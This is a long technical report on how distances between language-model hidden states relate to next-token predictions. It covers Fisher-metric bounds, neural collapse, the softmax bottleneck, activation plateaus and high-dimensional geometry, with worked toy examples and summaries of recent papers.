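To bound it, take the step gradually and define $K(u) = \ln \sum_s p(s \mid h)\, e^{u x_s}$, where $u$ runs from 0 to 1. Since $K(0) = 0$ and $K'(0)$ is the average of the $x_s$, the divergence equals $K(1) - K(0) - K'(0)$. The second derivative $K''(u)$ is the variance of the $x_s$ under the model's distribution at the point $h + u\delta$. A quantity that stays within an interval of length $R$ has a variance of at most $R^2/4$, and integrating twice turns this into $R^2/8$ (statisticians know the result as Hoeffding's lemma). Here $R$ is at most $D\lVert\delta\rVert$,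 so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_h \,\|\, p_{h+\delta}) \le \frac{D^2 \lVert\delta\rVert^2}{8}$$

The same bound holds when the two distributions in the KL divergence are swapped. Pinsker's inequality limits differences in probability to the square root of half the KL divergence, so the total probability of any set of tokens can change by at most $D\lVert\delta\rVert/4$.

Mabrok writes that two states close in Euclidean distance may produce very different token distributions. At the final state, this can happen only if the distance between them is not small compared with $1/D$. The most likely token can still change abruptly. If "cup" and "pot" are almost tied, a tiny change in the state can swap their order, and a program that always picks the most likely token will then write a different word even though the two distributions are nearly identical. The bound covers only one token, so the texts may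 still diverge later, as with the two kinds of bracket.

### How much a small step matters

The bound uses the worst case everywhere. For a short step one can do better, because the variance $K''(u)$ hardly changes along the way, and the divergence is then about half the variance at the starting point. With $\bar w = \sum_t p(t \mid h)\, w_t$ for the average unembedding vector, that variance is

$$\sum_t p(t \mid h)\, \langle w_t - \bar w, \delta \rangle^2 = \delta^{\top} G\, \delta, \qquad G(h) = W^{\top}\bigl(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\bigr) W$$

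Here $W$ is the table of unembedding vectors, one row per token, and $p$ is the list of probabilities at $h$. $G$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors when one draws tokens with the model's own probabilities. So

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_h \,\|\, p_{h+\delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} G(h)\, \delta$$

$\sqrt{\delta^{\top} G \delta}$ is the length of the step in the Fisher metric. Its relation to the KL divergence also holds outside language models. Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues (2022), in *Pulling back information geometry*, use it to measure distances in the internal spaces of other generative models, where the decoder may produce any kind of probability distribution. The softmax over inner products is what gives $G$ its simple form in language models. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared,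 learned, and controllable*, extends the formula to steps made in earlier layers and finds that it predicts the measured divergences well.

An example with three tokens and a two-number state illustrates both formulas. The unembedding vectors are $(1,0)$ for "cup", $(0,1)$ for "pot" and $(-1,-1)$ for "sink". The greatest distance between two of them is $\sqrt 5$, so $D^2 = 5$. At the state $(2,0)$, the logits are 2, 0 and $-2$, and the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The step $(0, 0.5)$ raises the logit of "pot" by 0.5 and lowers that of "sink" by 0.5, which changes the probabilities to 0.810, 0.181 and 0.009. The table compares this with the same step from a more confident state, and with a step of the same length from a state where "cup" and "sink" are tied.

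| State | Cup, pot, sink | Step | KL divergence | $\tfrac12 \delta^\top G \delta$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 0)$ | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | $(0, 0.5)$ | 0.0168 | 0.0154 | 0.156 |
| $(8, 0)$ | 0.9997, 0.0003, 0.0000 | $(0, 0.5)$ | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | 0.156 |
| $(3, -6)$ | 0.500, 0.000, 0.500 | $(0.447, 0.224)$ | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.156 |

The step from $(8,0)$ has less than a three-hundredth of the effect of the same step from $(2,0)$. It multiplies the odds of "pot" against "cup" by 1.65 at both points. But at $(8,0)$, 1.65 times a probability of 0.0003 is still tiny, and the KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so a confident prediction is hard to change. In the third row, by contrast, "cup" and "sink" split the probability equally, their vectors are the farthest apart, and the step runs along the line between them, so the bound is nearly exact.

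Direction matters as well as place. At $(8,0)$ the matrix is very nearly

$$G \approx 0.000335 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and a step along $(1,1)$ has a length of almost zero. Such a step raises the logits of "cup" and "pot" equally, and only "sink", which has no probability to lose, falls behind.

The quadratic formula is off by about 8% in the first row and 16% in the second. Zhang restricts the expansion to states where no token's probability is too close to zero. The second row shows why some care is needed, since its absolute error is tiny but its relative error is larger than the first row's. A sharply trained model makes many predictions like this.

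### Distant states that predict alike

States that are far apart can also give similar next-word probabilities. In the toy model, the states $(8,0)$ and $(20,0)$ are 12 apart, 24 times the length of the steps above, but the KL divergence from the first to the second is only 0.0037, less than a quarter of that for the half-unit step from $(2,0)$. If two states both give the same token a probability of at least 0.99, the probability of any set of tokens differs by at most 0.01 between them, however far apart they are. For example, *To be, or not to* and *It remains to* are both likely to be followed by "be", but their states need not be close together.

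A real final state can't move outwards like this, because normalisation fixes its length up to the learned factors. Just before normalisation, at the top of the residual stream, two vectors that differ only in length can be any distance apart and still give exactly the same prediction. GPT-2 and other older models also subtract the average of the coordinates first, so adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't change the prediction either.

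Even the final state can move a long way in some directions with little or no effect on the prediction. If all unembedding vectors have the same component along some direction, a step that way adds the same amount to every logit, and the softmax cancels it. Exact cases may be rare in a trained model, but near cases are common. Picozzi put the unembedding vectors into a standard form and computed the eigenvalues of $G$, which measure how much a step along each of its principal directions affects the prediction. In models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the 2nd to 80th eigenvalues fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank. At that rate, the 80th direction has about a fortieth of the effect of the 2nd, and the hundreds or thousands of directions after it have even less. Picozzi can predict these eigenvalues fairly well from each token's probability times the squared distance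 of its vector from the average. A direction matters if it separates tokens that have a real chance of coming next, and after most prefixes there are few such tokens.

The Euclidean distance between two final states limits how much their predictions can differ, but it is a poor estimate of the actual difference.

### Why training gathers prefixes with similar next tokens

Suppose the token that follows a prefix in the training data is $y$. The direction in which a small change of the final state lowers the loss $-\ln p(y \mid h)$ fastest is

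$$w_y - \sum_t p(t \mid h)\, w_t$$

that is, towards the unembedding vector of the right token and away from the average of what the model currently expects. If a prefix occurs many times, with next-token frequencies $\hat p(t)$, the average push is $\sum_t (\hat p(t) - p(t \mid h))\, w_t$. It depends on the frequencies and the present state, and on nothing else about the prefix.

If we treat every state as a free variable, hold the unembedding vectors fixed, and add a small penalty on the squared length of the state, the loss has exactly one minimum in $h$, because a convex function plus a squared length is strictly convex. Two prefixes with the same next-token frequencies have the same loss function, so their states must end at the same point. A transformer can't place its states freely, since it has to compute them all with the same weights, but training still pushes the states of such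 prefixes together.

Researchers first studied the effect in image classifiers. In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described neural collapse, which happens when training continues after a classifier stops making errors. The last-layer vectors of all images in a class converge to a single point, and the points for the different classes spread out at equal angles. Language models meet none of the conditions for this. They have more tokens than dimensions, some tokens are far more frequent than others, training stops early, and the same text can continue in several ways. For example, in TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written children's stories, a comma follows "Once upon a time" only three-quarters of the time (Wu and Papyan, *Linguistic Collapse*, 2024).

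They trained 230 small models, with 3.4 to 205 million parameters, on those stories and grouped the final vectors by the token that came next. In larger and longer-trained models, the spread within each group was smaller relative to the distances between groups. The token the model rated most likely was also more often the one whose group average was nearest to the final vector. Both trends went along with better predictions. Full collapse would also require the unembedding vectors to line up with the group averages, and they did not.

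The first of these trends is somewhat suspect because of how Wu and Papyan measured it. They divided the usual ratio (variance within groups over squared distance between them) by the squared distance again, so their measure falls whenever all vectors get longer, even if the shape of the cloud stays the same. They also report that the group averages got longer in wider models. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, found that a measure of this type had created a spurious trend across two orders of magnitude in an earlier version of the same work. With the plain ratio, the trend in pretrained models disappears or becomes irregular. This criticism doesn't apply to the agreement with the nearest average, which doesn't depend on the vectors' scale.

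Abrahao's own figures show that real models are far from collapse. In 14 models of the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, between 79 and 91% of the variance near the top of the stack lies within groups of states that precede the same token (69% in GPT-2 XL, an outlier whose group averages are almost parallel). This share is about the same in models a hundred times larger. Part of this variance is unsurprising, because prefixes with the same actual next word can have very different next-word distributions. "Cup" may follow one prefix with probability 0.9 and another with 0.01.

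Abrahao interprets the spread as stored context rather than unfinished collapse. A theorem supports this interpretation, though so far only for choices between two tokens. If the context determines which of the two comes next, the states have to vary along the direction that separates the tokens' unembedding vectors, and they have to vary more when the context contains more information about the choice. The measurements support the theorem's general idea but don't quite establish the interpretation. The distance between the averages of different tokens in a category rises and falls with the information in the context, but it accounts for only 4 to 13% of the variance, and the total variance shows no such relation.

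A theory that fits language better groups prefixes by the tokens that can follow them. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) let the states vary freely, as in the argument above, and shrink the penalty on length towards zero. In this limit the logits split into two parts. One part encodes the exact frequencies of the tokens that do follow a prefix. The other lowers the logits of the tokens that never do, and it grows without limit because a probability of zero requires an infinite logit gap. The growing part comes to dominate the state's direction, so the states of two prefixes with the same set of possible next tokens end up pointing the same way, even if the frequencies differ. A smaller component at right angles still records the frequencies.

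They checked this on a four-layer transformer with a width of 128, trained on simplified TinyStories with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct prefixes, until the loss was within about 0.0001 of the lowest possible value. The angles between its states matched the prediction well. A follow-up, *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), starts from the table of which words follow which contexts and finds that its main axes of variation correspond to concepts that no single word or context states explicitly. Both results describe the end point of training under idealized conditions. The proof requires a width at least as large as the vocabulary, but the models listed in the earlier table all have widths far smaller than their vocabularies, and no large model gets close to its lowest possible loss.

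Most long prefixes occur only once in the training data, so the set of tokens that follow each one has a single member. Taken literally, the theory then predicts that states record that token and nothing else. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, built artificial languages with this property. In the simplest one, an input such as "768, dark red, small circle" always leads to the label "red circle", which under the loss is no more similar to "red square" than to "blue star". After about 30 passes through the data, the states nevertheless grouped by shared colour and shape. After 10,000 passes, in the larger models, the grouping had faded and states with different labels were about equally far apart.

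Early grouping is probably what matters for real models, which see most of their text only a few times. A network that treats "dark red" and "light red" alike improves on many examples with one adjustment, while memorising each input takes longer. The later fading of this grouping may not carry over to real models. In the Pythia models, Abrahao found that differences between broad categories of next token make up 15 to 21% of the variance within the first thousand training steps and only 5 to 7% by the middle of training. In four of the six model sizes, the share then rises again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8.

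### What a narrow state cannot express

In a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the possible logit vectors $Wh$ all lie in a flat subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions (shifted, if the model has constants $b_t$). A matrix whose rows are the logits for any number of prefixes also has a rank, or number of independent rows, of at most 4,096. Zhilin Yang and colleagues named this limit the softmax bottleneck and argued in 2018 that modeling natural language requires a higher rank. If the true log-probabilities span more dimensions than the state allows, no setting of the weights can reproduce them all exactly.

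How much this harms prediction is less clear. Godey and Artzi (2026) point out in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, for a vocabulary of any size. If the unembedding vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, a state that points at token $t$ gives it the highest logit, and as the state gets longer, the probability of $t$ rises continuously from $1/V$ towards 1, where $V$ is the number of tokens. But two dimensions can't make every combination of tokens the most likely. With four tokens at the points of the compass, no state makes north and south the two most likely, because raising the logit of one lowers the logit of the other. A wide state allows far more combinations, but still not all of them.

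*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) tests the constraint on real text. It takes the next-token frequencies in training data after a sample of contexts and fits the best possible logits of rank 2,560, the width of a model with 2.8 billion parameters. These logits match the frequencies well, and better than the trained model does. The comparison favours the fitted logits because they can use any vector for each context, while the transformer has to compute its vectors from the text. Still, the result suggests that most of the model's error in that sample doesn't come from the bottleneck.

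Godey and Artzi think that the real harm occurs in training. The error signal, $p - \hat p$, has one number for each token in the vocabulary, but it reaches the rest of the network only as the $d$ numbers $W^\top(p - \hat p)$. In five model families, the part of the signal removed by this step has 95 to 99% of the signal's length. The part that remains is larger than these figures suggest, because the two parts are perpendicular and their squared lengths add. Removing a part with 98% of the length leaves one with 20%. A random subspace of 4,096 dimensions out of 128,256 would keep about 18%. The remaining problem is that $W$ does no better than chance, although a well-chosen subspace could preserve much more.

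They then trained two-billion-parameter models that differed only in the rank of the output layer. The model with rank 4,096 matched the final loss of the model with rank 32 using a sixteenth of the training data. This result doesn't separate the two explanations, because a low rank also limits what the model can express. Their experiment with an artificial language does separate them. Each text in that language repeats a single symbol, and a small width is provably enough to represent this pattern. But a model of width 576 learned it only when the language had 16,384 symbols, and failed at every learning rate they tried when it had 131,072. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) proposes a second route from the state to the prediction, partly to ease both problems.

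### Low rank over longer continuations

The bottleneck concerns the next token, but meaning was defined earlier in terms of everything that may follow. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) extend the matrix to include future text. It has a row for each history $h$ (here a text, not a vector) and a column for each pair of a future text $f$ and a token $z$. Each entry is the logit of $z$ after $h$ followed by $f$. The width of the state does not limit the rank of this matrix, because each combination of history and future has its own final state.

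They built such matrices from up to 10,000 histories and as many futures, with the 50 most likely tokens for each future, and found that low-rank matrices approximate them well. If the approximation were exact, every history would have a vector $\phi(h)$ whose inner products with fixed vectors gave the logits after every future. The bound from the start of this section would then apply to each future, so histories with nearby vectors would have similar continuations, not just similar next tokens. But $\phi(h)$ comes from the model's outputs and need not match anything inside the network.

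The singular values measure how much each further dimension contributes, and how fast they fall determines how well the approximation holds for larger matrices. They fall roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is above one half, some fixed rank is enough for any given accuracy, however large the matrix becomes. If it is below one half, the necessary rank grows in proportion to the matrix. Golowich and colleagues measured an $\alpha$ of 0.536 for OLMo-7b, an open model with seven billion parameters, and 0.374 for a smaller OLMo model before training, so the structure comes from learning. But 0.536 is only just above one half, so on an infinite matrix that followed this law exactly, halving the squared error would take about 15,000 times the rank. "Low rank" therefore describes the measured matrices fairly, but the term means much less when applied to all possible texts. *Provably Learning from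 Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) assumes this property and develops a theory of learning from it.

The most direct test used the approximation to write text. The row for each of 50 Wikipedia passages was expressed as a weighted sum of the rows for other passages. Those weights were then applied to the logits from the other passages at each step to generate 15 tokens. The resulting predictions were closer to the model's own than those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the same model with a shortened context. When the weights were chosen to match only the next-token logits, the approximation was good for the first token but much worse for later ones.

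## How changes in earlier layers reach the prediction

The prompts *She poured the tea into the* and *The minister spoke directly to the* both have "the" as their sixth token, so their states at that token are the same vector before the first layer, even though they lead to very different predictions. This can't happen after the last layer, because nearby final states always give similar next-token distributions. Between these points, the effect of a difference between two states depends on the remaining layers, which stretch some differences and shrink others. Those layers also bring in information from earlier positions, which may differ between the two prompts. The simplest approach is to start with a single prompt and change only the state at its last token.

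### Carrying the Fisher metric back

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector $\delta$ to the state at layer $\ell$ and lets the model carry on. The final state then changes by approximately $J\delta$. Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the remaining layers, a $d \times d$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the final state changes with coordinate $j$ of the earlier one. Since each layer adds its output to the running vector, $J$ is a product with one factor per layer:

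$$J = N\,(I + A_L)\cdots(I + A_{\ell+2})(I + A_{\ell+1})$$

where $A_k$ is the Jacobian of what layer $k$ adds and $N$ that of the last normalisation. Small effects compound in such a product. If each of 30 layers stretched one direction by 10% and shrank another by 10%, a step in the first direction would reach the top 17 times as long as it started, and a step in the second would keep 4% of its length.

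For a small change $\Delta$ of the final state, the KL divergence is about $\tfrac12 \Delta^\top H \Delta$, where $H$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors (the matrix $G$ of the previous section). Putting $J\delta$ in place of $\Delta$ gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top G\, \delta, \qquad G = J^\top H J$$

This $G$ is the Fisher metric at layer $\ell$. In the toy model with the tokens "cup", "pot" and "sink", the matrix at the final state $(2,0)$ is

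$$H \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.159 & -0.070 \\ -0.070 & 0.123 \end{pmatrix}$$

so a step along either coordinate matters about equally. Now suppose that the layers below multiply the first coordinate by 4 and the second by 0.1 on the way up. Then

$$G \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.54 & -0.028 \\ -0.028 & 0.0012 \end{pmatrix}$$

and a short step along the first coordinate has about 2,000 times the effect of an equally short step along the second.

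The bound for final states also applies to earlier layers, where it becomes $D^2 M^2 \lVert\delta\rVert^2/8$. Here $M$ is the largest factor by which $J$ stretches any vector at any point between the two states. At the final state, $M$ is 1. In earlier layers it is hard to compute, and nothing in the model's design keeps it small. If we knew only that each of 30 layers at most doubles a step, $M$ could be as large as about a billion, which would make the bound useless in practice.

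### How well the formula predicts real changes

In a single-author preprint from September 2026, Picozzi tested the quadratic formula on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, from six families, one of which (Mamba) isn't a transformer. Picozzi added small vectors to states a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model, and compared the measured KL divergence with $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\delta$, computed beforehand without any fitted constant. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

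The formula has to hold for any smooth network if the step is small enough, so this result is less surprising than it looks. But the test shows that the formula also holds for some steps large enough to measure.

Larger changes are a harder test of the formula. Picozzi used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, to remove single directions from states of Pythia-410M. Over 303 removals, the formula ranked the resulting divergences almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.997, compared with 0.896 for the size of the removed component. The formula could rank them this well even if its values were inaccurate. Picozzi also used $G$ to predict how much more a plain Euclidean step disturbs the output than the least disturbing step with the same intended effect. The measured ratio was 92% of the predicted one for the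 smallest interventions and 76% for interventions ten times as large, and this percentage fell as interventions grew in all 11 models.

### A few sensitive directions

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computed $G$ exactly at four depths of GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768. The eigenvalues of $G$ fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. The effective rank, which counts directions in proportion to their weight, had a median between 2% and 17% of the width, or roughly 15 to 130 directions, depending on the layer. A step in a random direction spreads over all 768 directions, so most of it lies along directions that hardly affect the prediction.

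They report an effective rank below 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions, or about eight directions, in the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. I would put little weight on the comparison with GPT-2, because they kept only 50 directions in these larger models, so the figure could not have exceeded 1.2%.

The unevenness of $G$ matters in practice when changing a model's states. Wang and colleagues changed states so that the model would prefer, for example, "runs" to "run" with a chosen probability, and measured how much this disturbed the probabilities of unrelated tokens. When they used ordinary Euclidean distance instead of $G$ to choose the change, the median disturbance was 1.3 times as large in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times in Llama and 2.5 times in Qwen. About three quarters of the way up the two larger models, where $G$ is less uneven, the difference was no longer significant. Picozzi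 found a similar decline with depth but much larger ratios, averaging 11.8 a quarter of the way up and 6.6 three quarters of the way up.

$G$ measures only how a change affects the next-token prediction at the same position, so a direction with no effect there may still affect later tokens through the key-value cache. The states of earlier tokens also influence the current prediction. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) uses the same kind of matrix to score how much each token in a prompt matters to the prediction.

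### Flat stretches and sharp borders

A matrix computed at one point can't describe a long path through activation space. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, followed such paths from one prompt's state to another's. They took the vectors $A$ and $B$ that two prompts produce at their last token after the first layer. Then they ran the model on the first prompt with $A$ replaced by

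$$A + \alpha(B - A)$$

for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and recorded how far the vector after the last layer moved.

Janiak and colleagues took pairs of prompts, gradually shifted the activation after the first layer from one prompt's value to the other's, and measured how the output changed. One pair was *The house at the end of the street was very*, for which the model's top prediction was "quiet", and the same words with "in" instead of "very", for which it was "a". In Qwen2-0.5B, the output hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly, then hardly changed again. For *She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist* and the same sentence ending in "dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. They conclude that activation space after the first layer is divided into stable regions with sharp borders, and that similar prompts tend to share a region.

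They repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. In untrained models the median curve was close to a straight line. The jump appeared during training and steepened as training continued. It was also steeper in larger models, up to the largest they tried, which had seven billion parameters. The regions are large compared with the pieces on which a network is exactly or nearly linear. A path typically seemed to cross a single border, while hundreds or thousands of the model's internal gates changed sign along it.

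The evidence that the borders exist is stronger than the evidence that they follow meaning. After one layer, a state still depends heavily on its last token, and the example pairs differ only in that token, so the regions may mostly separate words rather than whole prompts. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was also smaller in larger Qwen2 models. For the unrelated passages, the path ends with a state from the second prompt inside the context of the first, a combination no real text produces. Moving the interpolation up to the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B made the curve smoother, but it still had a clear jump.

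Borders limit what the Fisher metric $G$ can predict. In the middle of a flat stretch, $G$ is small along the path even when there is a border ahead. Two states on either side of a border can be close together and still produce quite different outputs. In these experiments, though, the states that real prompts produced lay on the flat stretches, so they seem able to move some distance before the output changes much.

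Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but named Gemma as an exception. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports flat stretches, called activation plateaus in the paper, in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception no longer holds for the whole Gemma family. The paper uses a different method, which also tests whether some directions are special.

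### Rotating a state until the plateau breaks

They start from the states of 30 five-token web texts after an early layer, usually the second. Each state $a$ is rotated towards a chosen direction, which keeps its length fixed:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos\alpha \; a + \sin\alpha \, \lVert a \rVert \, u$$

where $u$ is a vector of length one along the part of the direction that is perpendicular to $a$. The model computes on from $a(\alpha)$, and they measure how far the residual stream has moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over the 30 texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest $\alpha$ at which this response passes a threshold. For a pair of directions, the threshold is half of the smaller of the two maximum responses, so the name is a little generous: at that point the response is already well under way.

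Next they rotate towards mixtures of two perpendicular directions, with weights $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$. If the pure directions break the plateau at $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, they fit the angles $\alpha$ for the mixtures with

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

With $p = 2$ this is an ellipse, and once each direction is rescaled by its sensitivity, a mixture needs the same push as a pure direction. With a larger $p$, mixtures need a larger push. For two equally sensitive directions, $\sin\alpha$ has to be $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large for an even mixture as for either direction alone, a factor that never exceeds $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41).

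They compared several kinds of direction in Gemma-2-9B. A contrastive direction is the average difference between the states of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They built 33 of these, for properties like gender, wealth, natural language and programming language, and tested the 318 pairs that overlapped little. MELBO, a search method that uses no labels, looks for directions that change later layers as much as possible. The remaining candidates came from a sparse autoencoder. For comparison, they used random directions, average differences between randomly paired states, and the main axes along which states vary. The last column of the table is computed from the median $p$.

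| Directions | Median $p$ | Mean $p$ (95% interval) | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.6% |
| Random differences | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 0.3% |
| Main axes of variation | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | −0.5% |

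The effect is small but consistent. As they rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, $p$ fell smoothly from about 2.4 to 2.0. The mean $p$ for contrastive directions also stayed above 2, ranging from 2.24 to 2.63, in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, and when they changed the layers, the threshold, the source of the texts or the measure of response.

### What an exponent above 2 shows

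For very small steps, the squared response of a smooth network is a quadratic form like $\delta^\top G\delta$, so $p$ must be 2 unless the response vanishes to that order. An exponent above 2 therefore describes the response to larger rotations, where the Fisher metric at the starting point no longer fully describes it.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim connect an exponent above 2 with features, the properties of the input that a model represents and uses. If a model with $d$ dimensions stores more than $d$ features (superposition), their directions overlap, and each active feature produces a little noise along the others. In theory, a model that computes with such features must suppress this noise while still responding to the features. A quadratic response has at most $d$ independent directions of sensitivity, so it can't favour many more than $d$ feature directions over their mixtures,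 but a response with an exponent above 2 doesn't have that limit.

The theory therefore needs $p > 2$, and finding it was a real test, because $p$ could have been 2 for every kind of direction. But a high $p$ isn't enough to identify a feature. Preliminary searches for directions with the highest possible $p$ found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. The plateaus may also have another cause, such as a general robustness to noise, or later layers tending to push unusual states back towards the region where real states lie. Whatever the cause, I'd rely on the finding that the model treats the contrastive directions differently from random ones.

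The size of $p$ is harder to interpret. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. So the values in language models might come from imperfect estimates of directions along which $p$ is much higher. However, the toy network has two layers and an unusual activation function, and the researchers put little weight on its exact values.

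### Where in the depth the prediction forms

Rotating a state shows how it responds to being disturbed, but a prediction can also be read directly from the undisturbed state at each layer. The simplest method, the logit lens, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding vectors to a middle state as if it were the final one. A learned lens first multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant vector, both trained separately for each layer to reproduce the model's final distribution.

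Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained such lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer they found the directions on which its lens acts most strongly, and then measured how much these directions changed from one layer to the next. The similarity between neighbouring layers rises, stays roughly level and falls again, which they use to divide the depth into three phases:

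| Phase | Average share of depth | Learned lens agrees with the final prediction | Logit lens agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | from about 20% to 35% | about 1% |
| Middle | 59% | rising to about 56% | 3 to 10% |
| Late | 21% | rising further | about 30 to 50% |

In the early phase, the states spread over more and more dimensions. In the middle phase, the number of dimensions stays about the same, while the eventual prediction gradually gains a lead over the alternatives. In the late phase, the layers add much longer vectors (up to ten times as long), concentrated in fewer directions, and the prediction moves into a form that can be decoded with the unembedding vectors. Most of the extra layers in deeper models belong to the middle phase, while the number of layers in the early and late phases stays roughly constant or grows slowly.

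Much of what middle states contain about the next word isn't yet stored along the unembedding vectors, so the logit lens, which translates states directly into words, misses it and scores low. Some of the learned lens's early score of 20% probably comes from pairs like "Barack" and "Obama", which can be predicted without any layers. That starting figure is also uncertain, because Lombardo and colleagues elsewhere give 28 to 33% for the very first layer.

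The number of phases is partly a result of the method, which searches for one breakpoint in each half of the network and so tends to divide it into three parts. The accuracy of the lens rises continuously through all three. The changes in the late phase are better evidence of a real transition, because the length and spread of the added vectors come from separate measurements. All of this evidence is correlational and comes from two families of models.

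### When similar middle states predict alike

Within a single prompt, a small change to a middle-layer state usually has little effect on the prediction, because most directions are insensitive and the state tends to lie some way from a border. Changes along the few sensitive directions or across a border have larger effects. Euclidean distance doesn't distinguish these from changes of the same length that have little effect.

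Comparing states from two different prompts is harder, because the remaining layers read different keys and values. Suppose one prompt is *The museum bought the portrait (then in a private collection* and the other is the same text with a square bracket. If attention retrieves the bracket only in the upper layers, the two states at "collection" can be almost equal at a middle layer and still lead to ")" and "]". Even the exact Fisher metric at that layer wouldn't reveal the difference in predictions, because it holds the rest of the prompt fixed.

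The learned lenses give a rough estimate of how often a middle state is enough by itself to determine the prediction. A lens takes only the state as input and applies the same map whatever the prompt, so it gives very close states nearly the same prediction. Its top prediction matches the model's final one for about a third of positions by the end of the early phase and for just over half by the end of the middle phase. For the remaining positions, the missing information may lie in the earlier tokens, or it may already be in the state in a form that a single matrix can't extract. In later layers, the closeness of two prompts' states is therefore a better guide to whether their predictions are similar, but it guarantees similar predictions only at the final state.

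## Distances and angles in thousands of dimensions

So far, this report has called two states close if the distance or angle between them is small. Our intuitions about distance and angle come from three-dimensional space and fail in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, where random points are all about equally far apart and random directions are almost perpendicular. The states of real models don't follow this random pattern, because most of them point partly in the same direction.

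### Random points in 3 and in 4,096 dimensions

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\langle u, v\rangle}{\lVert u\rVert \lVert v\rVert} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert \lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and $-1$ if they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on their lengths. If both vectors have length $r$, the cosine determines the distance between them and vice versa, since $\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2r^2(1-\cos(u,v))$.

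The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. If we rotate the space so that one direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of a unit vector in the other direction. By symmetry, each coordinate of that vector averages zero, and its square averages $1/d$ because the $d$ squares sum to 1. In three dimensions, every cosine from $-1$ to 1 is equally likely, and half of all pairs form an angle below 60° or above 120°. In 4,096 dimensions, 95% of pairs form an angle between 88.2° and 91.8°, and fewer than one pair in ten billion has a cosine above 0.1.

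Distances behave similarly. Suppose every coordinate of every point is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The squared distance between two points is then a sum of $d$ independent terms that each average 2. Its average grows in proportion to $d$, while its standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt d$.

| | 3 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
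| Standard deviation of the cosine | 0.58 | 0.016 |
| Average distance between two points | 2.26 | 90.5 |
| Standard deviation of the distance | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Share of a ball's volume in the outer 1% of its radius | 3% | all but about $10^{-18}$ |
| Regions after cutting every axis in two | 8 | about $10^{1233}$ |

As the number of dimensions rises from three to 4,096, the average distance between points grows fortyfold, while the spread of the distances stays about the same. With a thousand points in three dimensions, the farthest from a given point is typically about twenty times as far away as the nearest. In 4,096 dimensions, the farthest is only about 6% farther away than the nearest, so "nearest neighbour" means very little.

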